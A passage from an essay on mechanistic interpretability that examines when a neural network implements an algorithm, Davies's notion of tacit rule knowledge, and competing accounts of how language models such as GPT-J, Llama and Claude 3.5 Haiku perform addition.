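The results were even more striking with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The task was to continue a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and outputs the other name. Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But with a non-linear translation, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex translation gave almost perfect agreement at every stage of training.

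These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Swapping a state with itself changes nothing, so no translation can correct the model's ordinary answers. But most swaps combine two different inputs, which gives the translation a chance to steer the model to the right answer. An algorithm can therefore match the model perfectly on such swaps even if the model can't do the task, and the score can reflect what the translation has learned rather than what the model has learned. Similarly, Lewandowski and colleagues' trained codebooks supplied much of what their random networks needed to run a program.

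In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the task with two pairs, reversible networks learned almost perfect translations for two of the three algorithms. They failed only with the third, which copies the first object into an intermediate variable and then works out the answer in one step. Agreement for that algorithm stayed at around 50% for every kind of translation, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks were too small. Geiger and colleagues describe the experiments differently, reporting that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify suitable interventions and that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. The theorem's assumptions require only that different inputs stay distinct and that every answer remain reachable, but Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as requiring roughly a one-to-one correspondence between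 the states of successive layers.

The results with untrained models show that bad translations are not always hard to learn, so researchers can't rely on that difficulty as a safeguard. But the experiments on trained networks don't show that researchers can easily fit incompatible algorithms to the same network. The two algorithms that matched almost perfectly, the two-step algorithm and one that computes only B1 before answering, are compatible because the second only leaves out a variable. The algorithm that copies the first object is incompatible with both, and it didn't fit.

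Most of the earlier experiments are also less vulnerable than the theorem might suggest. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads in Llama3-70B without recoding them, and Nanda and colleagues flipped Othello discs by adding a single vector at each layer. Such simple interventions leave little room for the researcher's mapping to compute the answer. The worry is most serious when researchers train a flexible mapping on the behaviour they want to explain.

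### Should only linear translations count?

The easiest remedy is to allow only linear translations. The proof then fails, because a linear function can't send arbitrary combinations of coordinates to arbitrary states. Linear translations would be preferable even if triviality weren't a concern, because the parts of a network mostly read its states by taking weighted sums. Later layers can therefore easily use a variable that a linear function can isolate.

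The Pythia results give this remedy some support. Non-linear translations did well throughout training, but linear ones approached perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them to favour linear translations, but they can't support the intuition with an argument. They also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even these may themselves learn part of the task.

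A linear rule could also miss real mechanisms, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case of a trained large language model storing a causally relevant variable non-linearly, although some variables need several dimensions. That is reassuring, but most researchers have searched with linear tools, so we would expect them to find mostly linear variables.

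The same disagreement arose over probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the model doesn't represent, while a weak one may miss a property that it does. Researchers proposed various ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one. They also tested how much a probe could achieve on its own, and that precaution applies well here. If a translation scores 95% on a trained model and 90% on the same model with random weights, training accounts for very little of the match. Such a comparison can't prove that an algorithm is the right one, but it would have revealed the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models.

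### Conditions for representation

Another possible remedy is to require that the network's states represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. If a child solves the task by the two-step algorithm, something in her mind should represent that the two faces have the same expression. Geiger and colleagues use Harding's three conditions for a state to represent a property in the context of a task: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

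In the two-step algorithm, B2 meets all three conditions. It normally equals 1 exactly when the second two objects are the same, and the answer depends on it. If both faces are smiling but we set B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents the faces, and the answer will be wrong unless B1 is also wrong.

These conditions would rule out many false claims. Information that a probe detects but the network never uses fails the second condition. But it's doubtful that we can use them to choose between translations. Geiger and colleagues argue that even a contrived translation can satisfy the requirements of information and use, because we can still intervene through it and get the expected effects. They think the circuit that answers in one step does, in a sense, represent whether the first pair is the same, although no state that affects the answer stands for this.

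Misrepresentation raises a further problem. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents this pair, but another algorithm, which counts the pair as the same by definition, matches the network perfectly. If the network implements that algorithm, it has misrepresented nothing. To call the answer a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits less well. Perhaps the first algorithm is simpler, or perhaps a larger system corrects the answer.

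So a theory of representation helps only if what a state represents depends partly on something other than its causal role within the network. Some philosophers accept such theories. If causal role alone settles what states represent, we have to choose an algorithm before we can say what they represent, and the choice of translation is still open.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues separate the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of how much that explains. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation between the two exists, however contrived, because a person can use the translation to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they add that such a claim may be true and still explain very little. A good explanation should also help us predict what the network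 will do in cases we haven't examined.

They give three reasons. We observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour. We may also want to know how it will change with further training. And tasks are usually open-ended, so no list of examples covers everything someone means by "compare two relations".

A child who solved the task with shapes and faces by using the two-step algorithm should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, her original success must have depended on something narrower. Sutter and colleagues found that their translation worked on new examples with familiar names but broke down when they tested it on a different set of names from the one they had trained it on. Holding back some examples at random is therefore not a strict enough test. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in ways that the proposed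 algorithm treats as irrelevant.

The hand-built network shows that this test can also limit a claim based on a perfectly good translation. On zeros and ones, the two-step algorithm matches every interchange intervention. But consider the input (300, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes. The network computes p = 300 and q = 1, and its output is

$299 - 0.99 \times 301 = 1.01$,

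which means no. The network goes wrong whenever one difference is more than 199 times as large as the other. It is therefore accurate to say that it implements the algorithm for binary inputs, but not that it has a general procedure for comparing relations.

Contrived translations should usually fail this test, because a translation that contains a list of answers can't help with an input that isn't on the list. Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm helps with prediction when the parts that carry it out belong to the way the network normally works, so that new inputs engage the same parts. They cite experiments in which researchers located variables with linear translations, then used them to predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task.

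One can object that this makes what a network computes depend on what interests us. Geiger and colleagues partly accept this, since they think claims about computation are connected to the aims of an explanation. But our interests only determine which new inputs matter. Whether a translation predicts the network's behaviour on those inputs is a fact about the network, and we can be wrong about it.

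I think their generous definition of implementation is less useful for disputes about language models. People who say that a model follows rules mean to disagree with people who say that it uses heuristics, but under this definition both could be right about the same model if they chose suitable translations. For that dispute, prediction is the best of the three remedies. Linear translations are a sensible default, and the conditions on representation serve as a check on whether the model uses what researchers find.

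### Knowing a rule that is written nowhere

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies distinguished tacit knowledge of a rule from two other relations a system can have to it. This distinction offers a response to the common objection that a network doesn't have a rule if nobody can find the rule inside it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models.

A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule as a statement and retrieves it when needed, as some older AI programs did. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, so it can conform to several rules at once. If all the cats in a set of pictures have pointy ears and slit pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, a network that sorts them correctly conforms both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils. In 1970, W. V. Quine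 raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked what makes one set of rules the one that guides speakers if several sets fit what they say and they can't state any of them.

Davies's answer was that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the transitions from inputs to outputs that the rule covers have a common cause. One mechanism must produce them all, rather than a separate one for each. Budding imagines a network that names the city in which a landmark stands. It might use one internal process for all prompts about the Eiffel Tower, however they are worded, and another for all prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. Or it might have memorised the answer to each prompt separately. Both networks could give the same answers, but interventions would distinguish them. Changing the shared process would change the answer to every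 prompt about the Eiffel Tower, while changing a memorised link would affect only one prompt.

A coin-sorting machine works in the first way. It sends every small coin to the left because they all fall through the same hole, though the rule "small coins go left" is not written anywhere in the machine. If someone covers the hole, every small coin goes to the wrong place. The hole makes the rule a true description of how the machine handles this whole class of coins.

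The same applies to the hand-built network. No weight or neuron contains the statement that two pairs match if both are the same or both are different. But the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ help produce every answer that depends on a difference in the first pair. If we hold both at 0, the network treats the first pair as the same on all 16 inputs, so it answers incorrectly on the 8 inputs where that pair differs and correctly on the other 8. A network with 16 separate detectors, one for each input, could give the same answers as the intact hand-built network, but disabling one detector would alter at most one answer. The hand-built network therefore has the rule in Davies's sense, while the network of detectors only conforms to it.

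### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

Davies set two further conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, which is easy to accept for a model that reads and writes text. Second, inputs that the rule treats alike must share some internal property that causes the same mechanism to process them. He thought neural networks with distributed representations fail the second condition. Their patterns for coffee, for example, vary with context, as Smolensky had pointed out, so no single pattern is present whenever an input concerns coffee.

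Budding replies that Davies required too much. Language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and she argues that this closeness is enough for the same mechanism to process them. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because a switch-like function can treat two neighbouring vectors in opposite ways. Two distant vectors might also feed into one mechanism. Her weaker condition gives researchers a reason to expect a common cause, but they still have to check that there is one.

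Her evidence comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on the language model GPT-J. They disrupted the model's activations until it could no longer complete a sentence about a landmark, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. MLP layers in the middle of the model were important. They next changed the weights of one such layer so that the internal state for "Eiffel Tower" would lead to "Rome" instead of "Paris". The model then also gave the new location in response to paraphrases that the researchers hadn't used to calculate the change, and its answers about unrelated subjects mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what we would expect if one mechanism produces the model's answers about the tower's location.

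Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. One mechanism may serve several facts, or a single fact may depend on several layers. Hase and colleagues later found that edits worked about as well at other locations as they did where Meng and colleagues' tracing had located the fact. Since the researchers calculated the edit to produce the answer "Rome", it may have created a new common cause that overrides whatever the model used before. The success with paraphrases shows that different wordings share some processing that the edit can act on, but it doesn't show exactly where the original fact was.

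Budding also leaves aside whether "knowledge" is the right word. Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it and having the concepts involved, but having a tacit rule may require neither. The choice of word matters less than the causal structure for questions about internal organisation.

Davies's test still requires us to choose a mapping, because it depends on what counts as one mechanism. In the hand-built network, $h_1$ responds only when the first object is 1 and the second is 0, and $h_2$ responds only when the first is 0 and the second is 1. Holding $h_1$ alone at 0 changes only four of the eight answers. We find a single cause for all eight only if we group the two neurons as one mechanism. With a contrived enough grouping, any network could pass the test for any rule, so the restrictions on translations apply to groupings as well.

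The test is still useful because it connects a claim about a rule to the range of cases the rule covers. Disabling a fairly small group of attention heads in Llama3-70B stopped the model from completing ABA and ABB patterns made of arbitrary tokens. So the model seems to have tacit knowledge of something like "repeat the first item", at least for the three-item patterns that Yang and colleagues tested. If the student researchers are right, Othello-GPT instead determines which discs have changed colour through many local mechanisms, none of which covers every square and direction. It would then conform to the general rule for flipping discs without having tacit knowledge of it, though it may tacitly know narrower rules, such as the one about a disc on A4.

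## Addition described in three ways

Addition is a good task for testing whether a model uses one general procedure or many local rules, because several procedures for it are well known. Researchers have described addition in language models in three ways that seem to conflict: as a large collection of heuristics, as an algorithm that rotates points on circles, and as two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that determines its last digit. The studies that found heuristics and rotations examined two of the same models, so differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement.

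### Addition on a clock face

The idea of adding by rotation comes from small networks trained on addition modulo a prime number. We add hours modulo 12, so 10 plus 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 227,000 weights to add modulo 113, where 60 plus 70 is 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out from its weights how it handles the others.

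The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their coordinates by two standard identities:

$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$,

$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$.

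It then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

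With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, and an answer wrong by 1 would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each circle alone scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one. When *k* is 14, for example, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998. But the circles with *k* = 35 and *k* = 52 give that answer a negative score. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, an answer wrong by 8 would score 1.40, and an answer wrong by 1 would score −1.97.

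This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores, 113 for each pair. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the prediction error, while removing all the others reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and the error rose by only 3%. So the formula fits the network's internal activations as well as its outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a network that learns to produce a picture of the sum.

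To follow how the network developed this method, Nanda and colleagues measured how well it performed at each stage of training using only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on its training pairs without them. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method developed, and the network came to depend on it even for pairs it had memorised, although its answers to new pairs remained poor. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the trigonometric method, which works with smaller weights than memorisation does.

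The sudden improvement came well after the general method had formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the general one until the last phase. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) fairly objects that the three phases describe training at a high level but don't explain why the weights change in this way.

### A second method with the same answers

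Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but then it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of multiplying their coordinates.

On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees as seen from the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 5, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees, in the opposite direction. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 are on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore compute the sum from the line the midpoint is on. It needs only absolute values to treat both ends of a line alike, and these are easy to build from ordinary neurons.

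The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer *c* is

$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$,

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that falls to zero for opposite numbers. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and for certain differences between the two numbers it was never right. With all its circles, the network answered every problem correctly, because each circle has different blind spots. A Clock network restricted in the same way showed no such dependence on the difference.

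The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the restricted Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula also explained about 75%. A formula can therefore fit a network's scores fairly well while describing the wrong algorithm.

A network's architecture largely determined which of the two methods it learned. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can perform, and it became more common as the researchers gave attention a larger role. Networks that relied more on their other layers tended to learn the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task used circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' methods mostly unexplained.

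Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one more abstract method. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, discusses a parallel case, Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another takes the remainder in a single step. Every program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder, but a program that carries out the remainder version may find remainders another way. Two different algorithms can therefore both correctly describe the same program, one more specifically than the other.

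### Thousands of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models that learned arithmetic only from general text: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short, such as "226 - 68 =", and each number was a single token.

When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, its first MLP layer adds information about each number. One neuron in this layer responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another responds to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads copy information about the first number, the minus sign and the second number to the last position. MLP neurons in the later half of the model then process this information. A neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of just one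 number, such as the first number being even, and often supply information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

Several neurons can together pick out the right answer, 158, even if none could do so alone. The neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Suppose a second neuron favours answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 meets all three conditions, so it gets the highest total even if each neuron contributes little. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of these general kinds and called the mechanism a bag of heuristics.

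The researchers located the mechanism by activation patching between arithmetic prompts with different answers. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with their averages over many arithmetic prompts, then compared the score of the correct answer with the highest score of any token. On a scale from 0, with everything replaced, to 1, with nothing replaced, the circuit in Llama3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.96. In the middle and late MLP layers, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of them, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of all problems right. The test identifies which components matter but not the method they use, so a trigonometric algorithm in the same neurons would also have scored well.

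The evidence for heuristics comes from the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. An automatic procedure compared them with a catalogue of patterns, and 91% matched at least one. A neuron matched a pattern if the prompts that fit the pattern overlapped by more than 60% with an equal number of prompts to which the neuron contributed most. This threshold is hard to reach by chance for a narrow pattern, but less so for a broad one. About half of all prompts have an even first number, for example, so a neuron that responded at random would overlap with that pattern by about 50%.

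Interventions provide better support. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on prompts that fitted the type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. They could also use the classification to predict which neurons mattered for a particular prompt. Disabling those neurons reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

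The heuristics account explained the model's mistakes less well. Wrongly answered prompts had more applicable heuristics on average than correctly answered ones, although one might expect the model to fail when too few apply. The heuristic neurons did add slightly less to the correct answer's score when the model was wrong, but this comes close to restating that the model gave the correct answer too low a score.

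Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000. Unlike the network for addition modulo 113, the model showed no switch between mechanisms. Its final heuristics accumulated gradually over this period and seemed to be the main source of its arithmetic ability throughout. Training can also move a model from a procedure towards memory. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters on written step-by-step solutions. It learned the procedure first and only later began to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps.

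### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's state for a number *a* is close to a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and a sine and a cosine for each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called this representation a generalised helix, because a point that circles steadily while moving along a line traces a helix.

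Each circle carries different information. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, a model would add 216 and 324 degrees. The sum of 540 degrees is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 129.6 plus 212.4 gives 342 degrees, the position of 95.

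Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing the model's state for the changed number with the fitted helix for the original one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 on average. Inserting the model's real state for the original number raised it by 8.3, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, which is good evidence that the result wasn't just due to a very flexible formula.

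In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, but acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that would multiply sines and cosines, and that the Clock might be one of several methods a model uses.

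The Pizza is an obvious alternative, because it also starts with circles for the two numbers and produces a circular representation of the sum. MLP layers do most of the adding in GPT-J, and Zhong and colleagues' small networks were more likely to use the Pizza when such layers played a greater role. The evidence that these models add with circles is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use the Clock in particular. One test would be whether GPT-J gives 90 a lower score for 20 + 70 than for 40 + 50, since 20 and 70 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 100.

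### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and Lindsey and colleagues developed the analysis in their study of the same model. Both studies used the kind of substitute model that had revealed the Texas step in the question about Dallas.

One path in Haiku estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 contributes to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The answer is 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

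Haiku's estimate already covers the whole sum, including whatever the last digits add to the tens, so it doesn't need a separate step for carrying. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones (6 plus 9 is 15), carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Haiku's description doesn't match its method because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way.

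The feature for 6 + 9 also works outside written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active when Haiku predicted the year of a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

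A rule about two last digits is local, but this one is useful in many kinds of text. It's also part of the school algorithm, which requires people to memorise the same single-digit sums. A mechanism can therefore rely on memorised facts and still be an algorithm, as long as it uses them systematically.

### How the accounts compare

| | Heuristics | Rotation | Size and last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
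| Models | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Main tasks | Four operations on numbers up to 300 | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Two-digit sums, and addition within other texts |
| Level of description | Individual neurons | Whole states, and the neurons that read them | Features of a substitute model |
| Main intervention | Disabling neurons lowers accuracy on the prompts they fit | A fitted helix can stand in for the state of a number | Swapping a feature for two last digits changes the last digit of the answer |

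The figures for how well each account fits are not comparable because they measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues found that 91% of important neurons match some pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with sines, cosines and straight lines. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, and all other neurons with averages, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the Clock explained 95% of the variation in output. The account of Haiku rests mainly on graphs of particular prompts and interventions on them.

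Some of these interventions are also stronger tests than others. Disabling heuristic neurons tests only the prediction that accuracy will fall. Replacing a number's state with a helix, or the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, tests a prediction about which answer will become more likely. A wrong account is less likely to pass this second kind of test by luck.

The rotation account and the account of Haiku predict similar mistakes. Suppose a model gives its four circles equal weight when it adds 36 and 59. The right answer, 95, scores 4. The answer 96 scores only 1.1, but 105 scores 3.8, because it differs from 95 only on the circle with period 100. Mistakes of ten should therefore be more common than mistakes of one, although the straight part of the helix would help to prevent mistakes of ten. Haiku's two paths should produce the same kind of mistake, since an estimate too high by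 ten, combined with the correct last digit, also gives 105. A list of heuristics gives no such prediction unless it specifies which heuristics are likely to fail.

This similarity suggests that the rotation and Haiku accounts describe related methods. The circle with period 10 and the path for last digits carry the same information. The circle with period 100 and the straight part of the helix carry information about size.

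Each of these models reads a two-digit number as one token or, in Haiku's case, at least has features for the number's approximate size. Models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently. *Clustering and Alignment* cites a 2024 finding by Quirke and Barez that transformers trained on longer sums processed the digit positions in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions.

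### Could the heuristics be parts of a rotation?

In Nanda and colleagues' small network, most neurons each respond to a combination of waves of a single frequency. Someone who studied these neurons one at a time could accurately describe each as a heuristic that favours certain regularly spaced answers, but together the neurons carry out the Clock.

The same might be true of a language model. The inputs to GPT-J's important neurons mostly rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds only when its input is high enough turns such a wave into something like a yes-or-no rule. For example, a wave with period 100 that peaks when the answer is 165 stays above 0.58 for answers from 150 to 180, the same range that the neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B responds to. The wave also rises above 0.58 between 50 and 80, but the straight part of the helix could suppress the response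 there. Similarly, a wave with period 10 that peaks at 158 would look like a rule for answers that end in 8.

However, the catalogue of heuristics includes rules about remainders after division by 3 or 7, which don't follow directly from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for periodic features in language models, and considered these features one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix captures less of what GPT-J uses when it divides by 5, multiplies by 1.5 or solves a simple equation. For these tasks, a general statistical summary of the model's states with the same number of terms did better.

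We also can't tell from a helix for the sum how the model produced it. If GPT-J represents numbers as helices, it will probably represent an answer as a helix too, whether it found the answer by rotation or with many local rules. The unexplained step is in layers 14 to 18, where the model turns the helices for the two numbers into the helix for the sum. Heuristics could carry out that step, in which case "rotation" would describe its result rather than its method.

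Both descriptions could then be true, much as both versions of Euclid's algorithm can describe the same program. They would conflict only if they made different predictions. Neurons that are parts of a uniform rotation should follow the same formula across the whole range of numbers. Researchers could fit that formula to the neurons' responses to some sums and check whether it predicts their responses to numbers left out of the fit. If the neurons instead implement independent heuristics, there is no reason to expect the formula to hold for those numbers.

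### Algorithms as short descriptions

Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges represent operations on data. The definition sets no limit on the size of the graph, so a list of thousands of unrelated rules could qualify. One proposal for distinguishing algorithms from such lists is to require that an algorithm be a much shorter description than the network that carries it out.

The Clock describes a network of some 227,000 weights with only five frequencies, five weights and one formula, and still predicts most of the variation in the network's output scores. But a short description isn't enough, because "It adds modulo 113" is even shorter and would be equally true of a Pizza network. The description must also predict the effects of changing the network's internal states.

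For a large language model, comparing a description with the task is more informative than comparing it with the whole network. A list of 3,200 heuristics is tiny next to 8 billion weights, so by the network comparison even a bag of heuristics would count as an algorithm. If each heuristic takes ten numbers to specify, the list for addition contains 32,000 numbers, about a third as many as a table of all 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300. The saving is modest, and the list would have to grow for larger numbers because each new range would need new rules. The school method needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

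By this test, Nikankin and colleagues' claim that the models don't use an algorithm implies that nobody will find a much shorter description of the same heuristics. This makes the claim clearer but also easier to refute. Research on multiplication modulo a prime gives a reason for caution. Earlier studies of networks trained on this task found that they used nearly all frequencies and had none of the Clock's tidy structure, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the structure appears when one relabels the numbers.

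Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 6 by 5, we can write them as the third and fifth powers and add the exponents to get 8. The powers repeat after six, so the eighth power equals the second, which is 2. Multiplying directly gives 30, which also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The network does the same kind of addition on circles. Relabelling made the description much shorter without changing anything in the network. There is no general method for determining when we have found the shortest description.

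The rotation account benefits most from the proposal at the level of whole states, where it needs only nine quantities per number and one rule for combining them. It is much longer at the level of neurons, because the formula for each neuron's input has 27 fitted values. GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons therefore need about 124,000 values, far more than the 10,000 answers they help to produce. The short version leaves out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Researchers would have to derive the neurons' behaviour from the rotation, instead of fitting each neuron separately, to show that the rotation is a short description of that step too.

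In Haiku, the path for last digits can be described briefly, as a table of single-digit sums with at most 100 entries. It is less clear whether the path for size has such a short description. "Estimate the sum to within five" is short, but the features that do this respond to particular ranges, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. If one rule determines where these ranges lie and how they combine, the whole path can be an algorithm even if each feature is a heuristic. If training settled each range separately, the path is closer to a coarse table of sums.

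## When training produces a general mechanism

Whether training determines a model's rules one at a time or all together matters most when the model gets unfamiliar input. A model with a separate rule for each range of sums should fail on sums outside those ranges, while one that computes every sum by the same rule should keep working. Researchers have trained networks under controlled conditions to see when a general mechanism forms. They have also used mechanisms found in a language model to predict which of its answers will be right.

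### Data that rule out shortcuts

Li and Webb trained transformers with the GPT-2 Small architecture (roughly 90 million weights) on ABA and ABB problems. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two items of another, such as "dax wug dax, fep zorp", with tokens drawn at random for every prompt.

To test whether a model had an internal state for the rule, they averaged its states at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. They then gave the model a new ABA prompt and, at every layer, subtracted the ABA average from the state at the third token and added the ABB average. A model that represents the rule separately from the tokens should then output "zorp" instead of "fep". The flip rate is the proportion of prompts on which the model gave the answer the opposite rule requires.

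| What varied in training | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The models trained on 200 examples also failed on ordinary new prompts, so the effect of the number of examples shows little more than that a network needs enough of them. The effect of tying tokens to roles is more informative, because all of those models were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind. When every token was tied, half the vocabulary filled only role A and the other half only role B. An ABA example therefore always ended in a token from the first half, and a model could learn to repeat the first item of the unfinished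 example whenever a completed example ended in such a token, without comparing any tokens.

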